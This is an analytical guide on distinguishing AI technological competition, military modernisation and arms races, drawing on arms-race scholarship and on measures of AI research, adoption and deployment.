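# How to tell AI competition, military modernisation and arms races apart

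## What the three categories mean and why the label matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human judgement, such as recognising objects in an image or drafting a report. Governments fund it, firms compete to sell it, and armed forces are using it in work ranging from drone swarms to office paperwork. Journalists and officials often call all of this an "AI arms race", but the phrase covers three activities that an analyst has reason to distinguish: competition over a technology, the modernisation of armed forces, and arms racing in the strict sense.

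### The three categories

*Technological competition* is rivalry between states, and the firms within them, to lead in researching, adopting or deploying a technology, whether or not anyone uses it for arms. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is an example. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, but most of its policies are civilian, such as permits for chip factories, a larger electricity grid, worker training and exports. Two of the 30 policy headings on the plan's web page name the armed forces.

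*Military modernisation* means replacing or improving forces, equipment and methods to keep them effective, with or without a particular rival in mind. In December 2025 the US Department of War (until that year the Department of Defense) announced that its staff would get Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth put the number of users at about three million. An organisation of that size would probably want such a tool even if it had no rival.

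In an *arms race*, two or more rival states arm unusually fast over a sustained period, largely in reaction to each other. Britain and Germany did this with warships before the First World War. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, treats that contest and the US-Soviet nuclear race as the classic cases in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

One state can fit several categories at once. The AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January lists seven priority projects. In one of them, Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies are to work out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Two more concern chatbots and the automation of office work. Under the same memorandum, the department is to draw on the hundreds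 of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. Because a single six-page document can cover weapons development, clerical modernisation and technological competition, it makes more sense to classify particular activities and particular relationships between states than whole countries.

The label has practical consequences. A government falling behind in a technological competition needs engineers, chips and customers, while one in an arms race has to work out what its rival will do next and may want to negotiate limits. A wrong label also distorts spending totals. Private firms make most AI investment, as Scharre points out, so adding their spending to the military total makes the "race" look much larger, even though most of the money buys no arms. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher quoted in Mecklin's *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence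 revolution*, warned that framing the competition in military terms could escalate it.

### Pairs of states and the security dilemma

An arms race is a relationship, so it is studied in pairs of states, which political scientists call *dyads*. The United States and China form a dyad, and so do France and Brazil, but only the first pair is in a *rivalry*, a lasting hostile relationship in which each state expects future disputes with the other. Many countries are adopting AI, but most pairs of them are not rivals and would not be in an arms race however much they spent.

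Rivals can alarm each other without meaning to. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem, the *security dilemma*. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which "many of the means by which a state tries to increase its security" make other states less secure. States can rarely protect themselves without threatening others, as a householder does by putting bars on the windows. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large could also raid another country's coast or cut it off from its colonies.

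When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged the British view half correct. Germany did intend its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked Germany's colonies and overseas trade, which the Royal Navy could seize in any quarrel.

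The dilemma can arise without weapons. In a footnote, Jervis reproduces part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but that was still better than being the only side without a railway. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. It also classed a railway as defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian.

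Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who observed that making a rival less secure can strengthen deterrence. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both sides end up no safer than before, or worse off. Scharre holds that "security dilemma" describes military competition in AI much more accurately than "arms race" does. Both terms can apply, though, because a security dilemma is a situation and an arms race is one possible response to it. Two governments can face the dilemma for decades while arming at an ordinary pace.

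### What kind of technology AI is

Railways, like AI, are a *general-purpose technology*, with uses across most of the economy. Scharre likens AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and contrasts it with a missile or a tank. General-purpose technologies can change the military balance without an arms race. Scharre cites figures showing that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late. Europe's share of world manufacturing reached 62 per cent by 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land surface. Much of that advantage came from factories that their owners ran for non-military reasons.

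General-purpose technologies are also hard to count. A naval attaché could count battleships, but a ministry may license a language model for writing memos and also use it to sort intelligence reports, all under an ordinary software contract.

Some critics go further and argue that there can be no AI arms race because, in the words of *AI and Arms Races*, published by the think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), "AI is not an arm". But steel was not an arm either, and navies raced with ships made of it. The argument does establish that states would have to race in particular military systems that use AI, since AI as a whole is too broad to race in.

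Among those systems, *automation* means that a machine does a fixed task, while *autonomy* means that it chooses among actions without a person directing each one. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), an appeal by AI and robotics researchers, classed weapons as autonomous if they choose their own targets. By that test, an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) is autonomous if it searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones are not autonomous as long as people make all the targeting decisions.

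Real programmes are often harder to classify. The Department of War's Agent Network project is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Such a system could merely automate staff work or could exercise autonomy over life and death, depending on which decisions officers keep for themselves. We can't tell which from a one-line project description.

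Autonomy matters to the security dilemma because machines are fast. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre treats this as a textbook security dilemma, in which one state hands more decisions to machines and its rival feels obliged to do the same to keep up.

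### How "AI arms race" entered public debate

The 2015 letter was an early and prominent use of the phrase. Its organisers announced it on 28 July at IJCAI, an international AI conference, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, now lists more than 34,000 signatures. The signatories wrote that humanity had to choose between starting "a global AI arms race" and preventing one. They thought a race was "virtually inevitable" once a leading power pressed ahead with AI weapons. Because autonomous weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, they expected every significant military power to mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists and warlords to obtain them soon afterwards. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They used the phrase to mean a future race in one class of weapon.

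Three years later people were using the phrase more loosely. On 9 April 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference in Washington: "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." He was complaining that America's adversaries understood what machine learning could do, and said it was time Americans did as well, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD official* (2018). Yet the Pentagon's proposed budget for 2019 would have raised funding for unmanned systems by 25 per cent, to $9.39 billion, according to figures cited by the Center for Public Integrity (2018), an investigative newsroom. Many unmanned systems are drones that a person flies by remote control, so the budget figure is no better than Griffin's remark as proof of a race in AI.

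By January 2026 American officials were treating the race as a fact. Hegseth wrote in the Department of War strategy that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future", and he used the phrase "the AI arms race" in a passage about designing software so that contractors can swap its parts quickly. The strategy called on the armed forces to build on their lead. Three days later, at SpaceX's base in Texas, Hegseth said that his department was done with running a "peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries were "running a wartime arms race", according to the department's transcript. The strategy treated the United States as already ahead in the race, but the speech implied that it was only now joining, which is close to what Griffin had said eight years before.

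According to CEPA, people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, criticise whoever is in charge, or win support for measures against a danger. Aims like these, rather than any attempt at measurement, motivated the earlier statements. The scientists of 2015 wanted support for measures against a danger, Griffin wanted the country to take machine learning more seriously, and Hegseth was attacking the procurement habits he had inherited.

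Scholars still object to the phrase "AI arms race". *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays on its limitations by diplomats, economists and others. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They add that a leader's advances help its pursuers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. These are good reasons to distrust the picture of a sprint with a winner, but they don't rule out an arms race in the scholarly sense, which has no finish line either. Britain and Germany, for example, could have kept building warships for as long as they had the money.

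### The questions an analyst must answer, in order

To get past the rhetoric, an analyst has to answer six questions using the evidence. The order matters because the early answers determine what to measure later.

1. Which definition of an arms race applies? Scholars set different thresholds, and the same pair of states can pass one test and fail another. The analyst should choose before looking at the figures, since otherwise it is easy to pick whichever definition gives the answer one wanted.

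2. What kind of technological competition is under way? Research creates new capability, adoption is organisations taking it into regular use, and deployment puts particular systems into service at scale. A state may lead in one and trail in another. Scharre, interviewed by Rodriguez, called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", meaning that the real test is which side's organisations can absorb the technology.

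3. What kind of modernisation is it? This means asking what the new equipment replaces, whether it automates a fixed task or acts autonomously, and whether the planners had a rival in mind. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has stressed that the department historically used too little AI, as Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report. That is a reason to catch up which would hold with or without China. Even modernisation aimed squarely at a competitor does not by itself amount to an arms race.

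4. How fast is military effort growing? The comparison is with *baseline growth*, the rate at which the state's effort would normally grow. A large budget proves little here, because a rich country can spend heavily every year without speeding up.

5. How far does each state's arming cause the other's? This is *reciprocity*. Two states may arm unusually fast in the same years for unconnected reasons, such as a war with a third country or pressure from industry at home. Until the analyst knows the motive, the neutral term is a *mutual military build-up*.

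6. What do the answers say together? Fierce technological competition and thorough modernisation, with military effort growing at its usual rate, do not make an arms race, however heated the speeches. Abnormal growth on both sides, with good evidence that each is reacting to the other, does make one, even if both governments deny it. Many real cases will fall somewhere between, and the verdict may differ from one kind of weapon to another, or from one decade to the next, within the same dyad.

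## Choosing a definition of an arms race

Politicians used the metaphor of an arms race long before scholars defined it. *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) traces its first use in the House of Commons to March 1894, when the radical MP William Randal Cremer attacked a "mad race of naval expenditures". Scholars have since proposed tests for what counts as an arms race, with very different results. In 1958, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 13 arms races since 1840, while Grant Hammond found four between 1840 and 1991.

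### What the main definitions require

The most influential definition comes from Huntington (1958). *Arms Races* defines an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. *Progressive* means that the increases continue, so a single large purchase is not enough. *Peacetime* excludes states that are already fighting each other. *Competitive* excludes states that arm for reasons of their own, such as the United States in the 1880s and 1890s, when it enlarged its navy without apparent regard to any other power. Huntington limited a race to two sides and thought that a "general" arms race among many powers was a fallacy, because it was either several two-sided contests or no contest at all. By his definition, a worldwide rise in spending on military AI would not be an arms race.

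Under this definition, an arms race requires both sides to have relative goals. A coastguard that wants enough drones to watch its own shoreline has an absolute goal, while one that wants twice as many as the country across the strait has a relative goal. Britain historically had both kinds, setting its number of battleships by comparison with other navies and its number of cruisers by the needs of its empire. Official statements are a poor guide to which kind of goal a government has, since Huntington found that governments often present a relative goal as an absolute one, either to mislead their rivals or to avoid thinking about the balance of power.

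Huntington added two conditions. First, the two forces must be militarily relevant to each other, which rules out a race between army divisions and battleships. The forces can still differ in kind, as when one side builds bombers and the other builds air-defence fighters. By the same logic, one state's drones and another's anti-drone systems could make a race. Second, each government must have some idea of what the other has, though that idea can be badly wrong. In 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

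In 1971 Colin Gray, a scholar of strategy, proposed a looser definition, which he quotes in a note to a later review, *Arms races and other pathetic fallacies* (Gray, 1996). It requires two or more parties that see themselves as adversaries, that increase or improve their arms "at a rapid rate", and that shape their forces with "a general attention" to one another's past, present and expected behaviour. Gray added speed to Huntington's requirements and dropped the requirement of peacetime. The parties need not be states. His 1971 article, *The Arms Race Phenomenon*, cites the Ulster Volunteers and the Irish Volunteers, rival militias that armed themselves between 1910 and 1914, as a clear case. Almost any two hostile governments pay general attention to each other, so in practice the definition excludes cases mainly by requiring that arms increase or improve rapidly.

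The political scientist Michael Wallace wanted to know whether arms races make disputes more likely to end in war, so he needed a definition he could apply to spending figures. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), a rivalry counts as an arms race only if both states' military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, and because of the rivalry rather than domestic pressures. Once analysts agree on what growth is normal, they can use budgets to check the growth, but they need other evidence to establish its cause.

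### Hammond's eight criteria

Hammond's *Plowshares into Swords* (1993) sets the most demanding test, with eight criteria meant to separate arms races from the ordinary behaviour of armed states. Koh's *An Arms Race in Southeast Asia?* lists them and reports Gray's objections.

| Hammond's criterion | Gray's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Two or more participants, in an essentially two-sided relationship | None reported |
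| 2. A specific adversary or potential adversary | None reported |
| 3. Military and diplomatic planning that rests directly on the other side's capabilities and intentions | Hard to measure |
| 4. Strong public hostility between the parties | Hard to measure |
| 5. Political and military links between the rivals' forces and strategies | Hard to measure |
| 6. An extraordinary and consistent rise in defence effort, above 8 per cent a year | The figure seems arbitrary |
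| 7. A focus on one weapon or one type of warfare, with an explicit target ratio to the opponent's forces | Unnecessary, because it happens so often |
| 8. The aim of dominating the rival through intimidation | Too narrow, since states also race to deter a rival, to fight better if war comes, or to keep the rival from dominating them |

Hammond found only four cases that meet all eight criteria: Japan against Russia (1895–1904), Germany against Britain (1902–1912), France against Germany (1911–1914), and a contest among Japan, the United States and Britain (1916–1922). The last had three participants, so it does not fit the first criterion well. Huntington had counted the French and German army build-ups of 1874 to 1894 as an arms race, but Hammond called them a "military competition". Hammond classed ten shorter episodes as panics, or abortive races.

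Gray's complaints about the sixth and eighth criteria are persuasive. A state that expands its forces by 7 per cent a year in answer to a rival is behaving much like one that expands them by 9 per cent, and a frightened state can race as hard as an ambitious one. His complaint about measurement is weaker. The third criterion is close to Huntington's requirement that each side base its goals on the other's forces, and without something like it, two unconnected build-ups would count as a race. If evidence of planning is hard to find, the analyst should keep the requirement and report less confidence.

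By 1996 Gray had rejected his own definition of an arms race, and he concluded that the term could not be "defined usefully" (quoted in Costlow, Peters and Balzer, *A Misleading Metaphor*, 2023). In a note to his review he thanked A. A. Milne for the chapter in which Pooh and Piglet follow their own tracks, thinking they belong to a Woozle.

Historians have been less pessimistic. Mahnken and colleagues write that arms races are easier to identify than to define, and that scholars largely agree on the major cases. Huntington and Hammond both include the Anglo-German naval contest and the Franco-German contest of 1911 to 1914. But one of their lists has 13 cases and the other has four, so their agreement can't extend much beyond the famous examples.

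### A scale instead of a yes-or-no test

Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, used *arms dynamic* for all the pressures that make states acquire armed forces and change the size and quality of the forces they have. In its ordinary form, the arms dynamic produces what he called maintenance of the military status quo, such as the routine replacement of ageing equipment, and in its most extreme form it produces an arms race. Andrew Tan's *The Arms Race in Asia* (2013) describes a grey area between the two. Buzan and Eric Herring revised the scheme in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), where they reserved "arms race" for cases in which states are "going flat out or almost flat out" in competitive military investment. Milder cases are often called *arms competition*.

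Southeast Asia shows why the middle of the scale is useful. Military spending there rose by 57 per cent between 2006 and 2015, according to figures Koh cites. Vietnam bought six submarines to make any Chinese attack more damaging for China. Singapore strengthened its forces to guard against uncertainty rather than a particular enemy. China spent about $215 billion on its military in 2015, compared with about $40 billion for all of Southeast Asia. The build-up went beyond routine replacement, but it is hard to describe these countries as arming as fast as they could, or as competing with China on nearly equal terms. Koh concluded that "arms race" did not really apply and that most academics would prefer "arms competition". If the only choices were "arms race" and "no arms race", an analyst would have to exaggerate the build-up or dismiss it.

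A scale also makes change easier to describe. An analyst can report that two states have moved from maintenance towards racing without having to name the year an arms race began.

The weakness of Buzan's scale is that nobody has defined the points along it. People can disagree about what counts as "almost flat out", and Buzan himself warned that rapid technological change blurs the boundary between maintenance and racing. When equipment goes out of date quickly, a state has to keep replacing it just to maintain its position. AI makes this problem worse. An army that updates its drones' software every few months may be racing a rival, or may only be keeping the drones usable.

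According to Koh, Buzan and Herring shared Gray's doubts about Hammond's criteria but kept the term "arms race". They thought racing showed an intensified political rivalry and consumed more resources than milder forms of the arms dynamic. Those are good reasons to keep a separate term for the most extreme form.

### Build-ups and motives

Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou count a mutual military build-up as an arms race only once we know that competition between the two sides is driving it. Otherwise it may be a coincidence, which is especially likely when a state has several opponents, when a large war pushes up spending around the world, or when military technology changes everywhere at once. The last case is a particular concern with AI because many armed forces are adopting it at the same time for overlapping reasons.

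As a shortcut, some researchers treat any build-up between rivals as an arms race. Nioutsikos and colleagues object that rivalries last too long for this to work. By one common measure, Greece was in a single rivalry with the Ottoman Empire, and then with early republican Turkey, from 1827 to 1930. The two sides' motives for buying arms changed many times during that period.

Their best example comes from the last years of the Ottoman Empire. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottoman government set out to acquire two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered ships of its own, but they would arrive later. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and a senior officer, Ioannis Metaxas, therefore began to explore a preventive war, before the Ottomans gained the advantage at sea. The First World War broke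 out first, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. Spending figures might show the orders on both sides, but not that each government was reacting to the other or that Greece was considering attacking first. Some quantitative studies have found no mutual build-up at any point between Greece and the Ottoman Empire or its successor, Turkey, despite their four wars.

A definition that requires a particular motive is hard to apply, however. In a 1971 article, Gray pointed out that decisions aimed at a rival are hard to separate from decisions taken for domestic reasons. A government also can't safely ignore a rival's new weapons just because it believes the rival bought them to please its shipbuilders. This suggests how a build-up that began for domestic reasons can become a race. The first state arms to create jobs, the second arms in reply, and the first arms again because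 of the second. An analyst who examined only the initial motives would miss the race.

### Races in quantity and races in quality

Huntington also distinguished races in quantity, in which states expand the forces they already have, from races in quality, in which they replace existing weapons with better kinds. Most races involve both.

France and Germany raced mainly in quantity before 1914. In its army bill of 1880, Germany added 25,000 men and gave military reforms abroad as the reason. After France made more of its young men liable for service in 1889, Germany added another 20,000 in 1890. Counting soldiers gives a fair picture of a contest like this.

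The naval race between Britain and France in the middle of the nineteenth century was largely about the quality of ships. By 1858 France had caught up in steam-powered ships of the line, with 29 on each side, although Britain still had far more sailing ships. France then turned to ironclads, which were warships with metal armour. In May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction, and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, with 19 to France's 13. An observer who counted all warships together would have seen a comfortable British lead and missed the years when it was in doubt.

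Huntington compared a race in quantity to a marathon and a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. The side with more resources and determination tends to gain a lasting lead in a race in quantity, but in a race in quality each new type of weapon gives the weaker side another chance. He therefore expected races in quality to keep rivals roughly equal and to be less likely to end in war.

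His most useful finding for measuring military AI is that a race in quality need not raise military budgets, because states can pay for new weapons by giving up old ones. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain was introducing the dreadnought and Germany was following. American military budgets also fell at first when the forces adopted nuclear weapons in the 1950s. A definition based only on surging budgets would exclude both cases. It could also exclude an AI race, since new software can make an existing fleet of drones much more capable at little cost.

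### The US-Soviet nuclear competition

People who believe in arms races usually treat the nuclear contest between the United States and the Soviet Union as the prime example. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, gave the standard account in 1967. He wrote that a build-up of nuclear forces on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that this fuelled the race.

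The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought almost every part of this was wrong. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, began by asking what "arms" meant. The word could refer to budgets, launchers, warheads, explosive power or accuracy, and whether there was a race depended on which of these was measured. American spending on strategic forces (long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them) had been falling steeply since a peak between 1956 and 1961, so by that measure the United States was not speeding up.

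Wohlstetter then tested the claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet plans and built too much in response. He took 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defense secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972 and compared them with what the Soviet Union deployed. In a second article, Wohlstetter (1974) reported that the number deployed exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top in 42.

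That is strong evidence against the idea that exaggerated fear drove American policy in the 1960s. But the forecasts amount to fewer than 51 independent tests, because many of them covered the same steep Soviet build-up. The series also begins just after the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans had expected many more Soviet intercontinental missiles than appeared. And we can't learn from forecasting errors whether the two sides were reacting to each other, only whether one was overreacting to inflated estimates.

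Two classified studies examined how each side reacted to the other. According to Costlow and colleagues, a 1973 study at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found the interaction sluggish and episodic, with responses too varied for any general model, and a Pentagon history finished in 1981 found that the two sides responded slowly and selectively and did not imitate each other. Costlow and colleagues conclude that officials should drop the term "arms race". The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* likewise concludes that history disproves the action-reaction account. These conclusions are not independent, since Matthew Costlow works at the institute and both works oppose using fear of a race as a reason to hold back American nuclear programmes. But their case depends on the older studies, which agree that one side's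 actions were not tightly linked to the other's.

Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, accepted that finding but still thought there was an arms race, even if the United States had chosen "only to jog while the Soviet Union has been running". He described a Soviet defence establishment that moved with the country's five-year plans and could not counter each American programme as it appeared. He found reactions at two other levels. A large shift in the American defence budget, like the one during the Korean War, would eventually show in Soviet budgets. Soviet forces also tried to counter the threats posed by particular American weapons through tactics and technical details. Most major Soviet programmes fell between these two levels and were not reactions to American ones.

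The verdict therefore depends on the definition:

- **Huntington** counted the contest as an arms race from 1946. His definition requires each side to set its goals by the other's forces, but it does not require a prompt reply to every new weapon.
- **Gray's 1971 definition** fits if improvements count as well as numbers. When the Soviet Union caught up in land-based missiles, the United States moved on to missiles with several warheads, as the editor of a 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay noted.
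- **Wallace's approach**, if applied to strategic forces alone, gives a no for the years in which American strategic spending was falling.
- **Hammond** left the contest off the list of arms races.
- **Buzan and Herring's wording** is hard to square with a state that was jogging. On their scale, the 1970s look more like a competition than a race.

The studies of the 1970s refute McNamara's theory of how the arms race worked, but they don't show that there was no race. Each superpower treated the other as its main enemy, closely watched the other's weapons and kept improving its own. It is reasonable to call that an arms race, mostly in the quality of weapons. The label fits least well in the years when one side was letting its strategic budget shrink.

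### Stating the choice

After choosing a definition, the analyst should name the states, the years and the class of weapons. "The superpowers were in an arms race" is too vague to check. A better version would be "By Gray's 1971 definition, the United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race in strategic nuclear weapons from 1962 to 1972." A critic can test that claim and see that it does not cover tanks or the 1980s. For military AI, the class of weapons might be armed drones or systems that select targets.

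The working definition of an arms race is sustained and unusually rapid arming that rivals undertake largely in reaction to each other. It takes speed from Gray and Wallace, and mutual reaction from Huntington. "Arming" includes improvements to weapons, because the definition would otherwise miss races in quality. It leaves out Hammond's requirement that each side seek to dominate, since fear can also drive a race. It also leaves out Huntington's requirement of peacetime, which would rule out Russia and Ukraine from the start, however closely each was copying and countering the other's drones.

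Finally, the analyst should say which requirement would change the verdict if it were dropped. In the US-Soviet example, the verdict depends on counting improvements as well as numbers. If the deciding requirement is that the states are at peace, two people who disagree about the label may agree on all the facts. If it is that the states are reacting to each other, they probably disagree about why the states are arming and will need better evidence to settle it.

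## Measuring technological competition in research, adoption and deployment

No single count can show who is ahead in AI the way counting battleships gave a fair idea of which navy was ahead in 1910. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at CEPA, lists several possible measures, including research spending, manufacturing capacity, business adoption and military systems in service. He complains that there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". The best defence is to measure research, adoption and deployment separately and to report all three, including any results that contradict the analyst's conclusion.

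### Research

The most direct measure of research is a count of leading models by where their developers are based. Leading models are usually the top scorers on public tests called benchmarks. The count reflects what the technology can do now, but it omits models that laboratories have not released, and it goes out of date quickly. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding repeated his judgement that China's language models trailed by "years, not months". Sixteen months later, DeepSeek released its reasoning model, four months after OpenAI had released its own.

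Computing power is a better guide to what a country could attempt next. Analysts measure it by the number of advanced chips or the capacity of the data centres that house them. Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that big American cloud companies alone invested more than $300 billion in data centres, computing and other infrastructure in 2025. That figure overstates investment in research, because the same data centres also run finished models for customers. The location of the chips also doesn't determine who can use them. When Ding testified, Chinese laboratories could still legally rent advanced American chips through cloud services. Lewis adds that a competitor can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together or by writing better software.

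The number of researchers changes more slowly, since people take years to train, but a simple headcount ignores differences in ability. Ding tried to correct for this by counting only universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 China had 29 such universities and the United States had 159, a much wider gap than one would expect from total numbers of computer science graduates.

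Counts of published papers have a similar problem. Daniel Hook, head of the research-data company Digital Science, found that China's AI research output had overtaken the combined output of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, according to Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research*. Two years earlier, Ding had warned that claims of a Chinese lead tended to rest on journal articles, although conference papers are often a better sign of top talent in such a fast-moving field. An analyst should check which kind of paper a ranking counts before using it.

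### Adoption

The ideal measure of adoption would be the share of firms and public agencies that use AI regularly, broken down by size and industry. The best worldwide figures cover individuals instead. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 per cent. In 26 economies the share was above 30 per cent. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore at 63.4 and Norway at 48.6, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United States, home to many of the leading laboratories, ranked 21st at 31.3 per cent.

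*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft arrives at these numbers. The company starts with anonymised records of activity on its own products, then scales them up to account for people who use other devices and for differences in internet access and population. The original version covered 147 economies, and the results rose strongly with national income. A rich country will therefore rank well without any special effort, so the interesting cases are countries that rank much higher or lower than their income would predict.

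The measure has several weaknesses for an analyst of rivalry. It counts someone who tried a chatbot during the period the same as someone who relies on one all day, and that difference can be large. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) cites an April 2024 Reuters Institute survey of six countries, in which 7 per cent of American and 1 per cent of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT daily, and many people had tried such tools only once or twice. The measure also gives a student's homework the same weight as an engineer's design work, and it leaves out factories that inspect parts with older kinds of AI. Coverage is thin in some of the countries an analyst of arms races would most want to know about. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes this problem in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

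Surveys of firms would fix some of this, but a firm may say it uses AI because one department bought a licence. Better questions are how many employees use the system each week, or which tasks the firm could no longer do without it.

### Deployment

To measure deployment, an analyst picks one system, such as a driverless taxi, a warehouse robot or a named chatbot, and finds out how many are in service, where they are and how much work they do. Unlike measures of research and adoption, this shows whether a country can build and run a system in large numbers at a price people will pay. It doesn't show how widely the country uses other technologies. According to Ding, China deployed mobile payments and high-speed rail on an enormous scale while its businesses were slow to take up industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software. An analyst who judged Chinese digital technology by its payment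 apps would therefore have overrated the rest of the economy.

There is no worldwide register of AI systems in service. The nearest figure is for generative AI as a whole, which reached more than 1.2 billion users in under three years, according to a Microsoft study cited in Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*. That is more than the later adoption estimate implies, since 17.8 per cent of the roughly 5.3 billion people of working age is a little under a billion. The larger number may include people who tried a tool once and gave it up.

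Counts of systems can also mislead when one customer receives many at once. The Pentagon gave its whole staff a chatbot, but this counted as adoption only to the extent that staff kept using it.

Scale in civilian markets can matter to armed forces even when nobody planned it. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that high-volume commercial markets increasingly drive military as well as economic performance. American forces depend on crewed ships and aircraft, and on missiles that cost millions of dollars each and are produced only in the hundreds or thousands a year. A country that makes large numbers of cheap drones and robots for civilian customers has factories and suppliers that could also serve an army. Civilian deployment is therefore worth recording carefully, though having the capacity to arm is different from arming.

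### Market share as a single measure

Lewis would avoid most of these difficulties by looking at sales. He regards company revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success because they reflect both how well a product performs and how well its maker innovates. For countries, he would use national income and market share. This approach has merit because customers who spend their own money have a reason to find out whether a product works, and a company's audited sales are harder to inflate than a government's list of AI projects.

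Revenue undercounts anything that people get for free. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) points out that China has emphasised open models. Anyone can download an open model, so it can spread through thousands of firms and earn its developer very little. Revenue also doesn't measure how much buyers benefit. A country whose hospitals, banks and farms used foreign AI well might gain more than the country that sold it, despite having a tiny share of the market.

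Market share also depends on which part of an industry the analyst measures. Lewis writes that the American private sector dominates the production of key technologies such as semiconductors. Ferguson lists semiconductors among industries in which the United States has fallen far behind China and other countries. Sales figures support Lewis, because American firms design and sell many of the most advanced chips, but factory locations support Ferguson, because a large share of those chips are made in Taiwan. Market measures are therefore useful for checking other figures, especially official boasts, but they can't replace those figures.

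### Why the spread of a technology matters more than its invention

Ding has made the fullest case that a lead in research need not bring a lead in anything else. He calls the ability to produce new breakthroughs *innovation capacity* and the ability to spread them through the economy *diffusion capacity*. Countries strong in one are often strong in the other, because inventors get a head start and some know-how is hard to learn from a distance. But a country can also be strong in only one. By one estimate Ding cites, 93 per cent of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

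The argument depends on the fact that general-purpose technologies bring little benefit until other people invent things to go with them. Electricity, for example, raised productivity after factories reorganised their floors around it and households bought refrigerators and washing machines. A country that invents such a technology but makes no changes of this kind will gain little from it.

Ding's main historical example is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain. Electricity and chemicals were the glamorous new industries, and Germany had outstanding chemists. Ding argues that the United States rose because it used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, which let factories make standard, interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread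 more widely through the American economy, and the productivity boom of the 1990s was American. Ding adds that observers after the Second World War overestimated Soviet technological strength because they concentrated on Soviet science.

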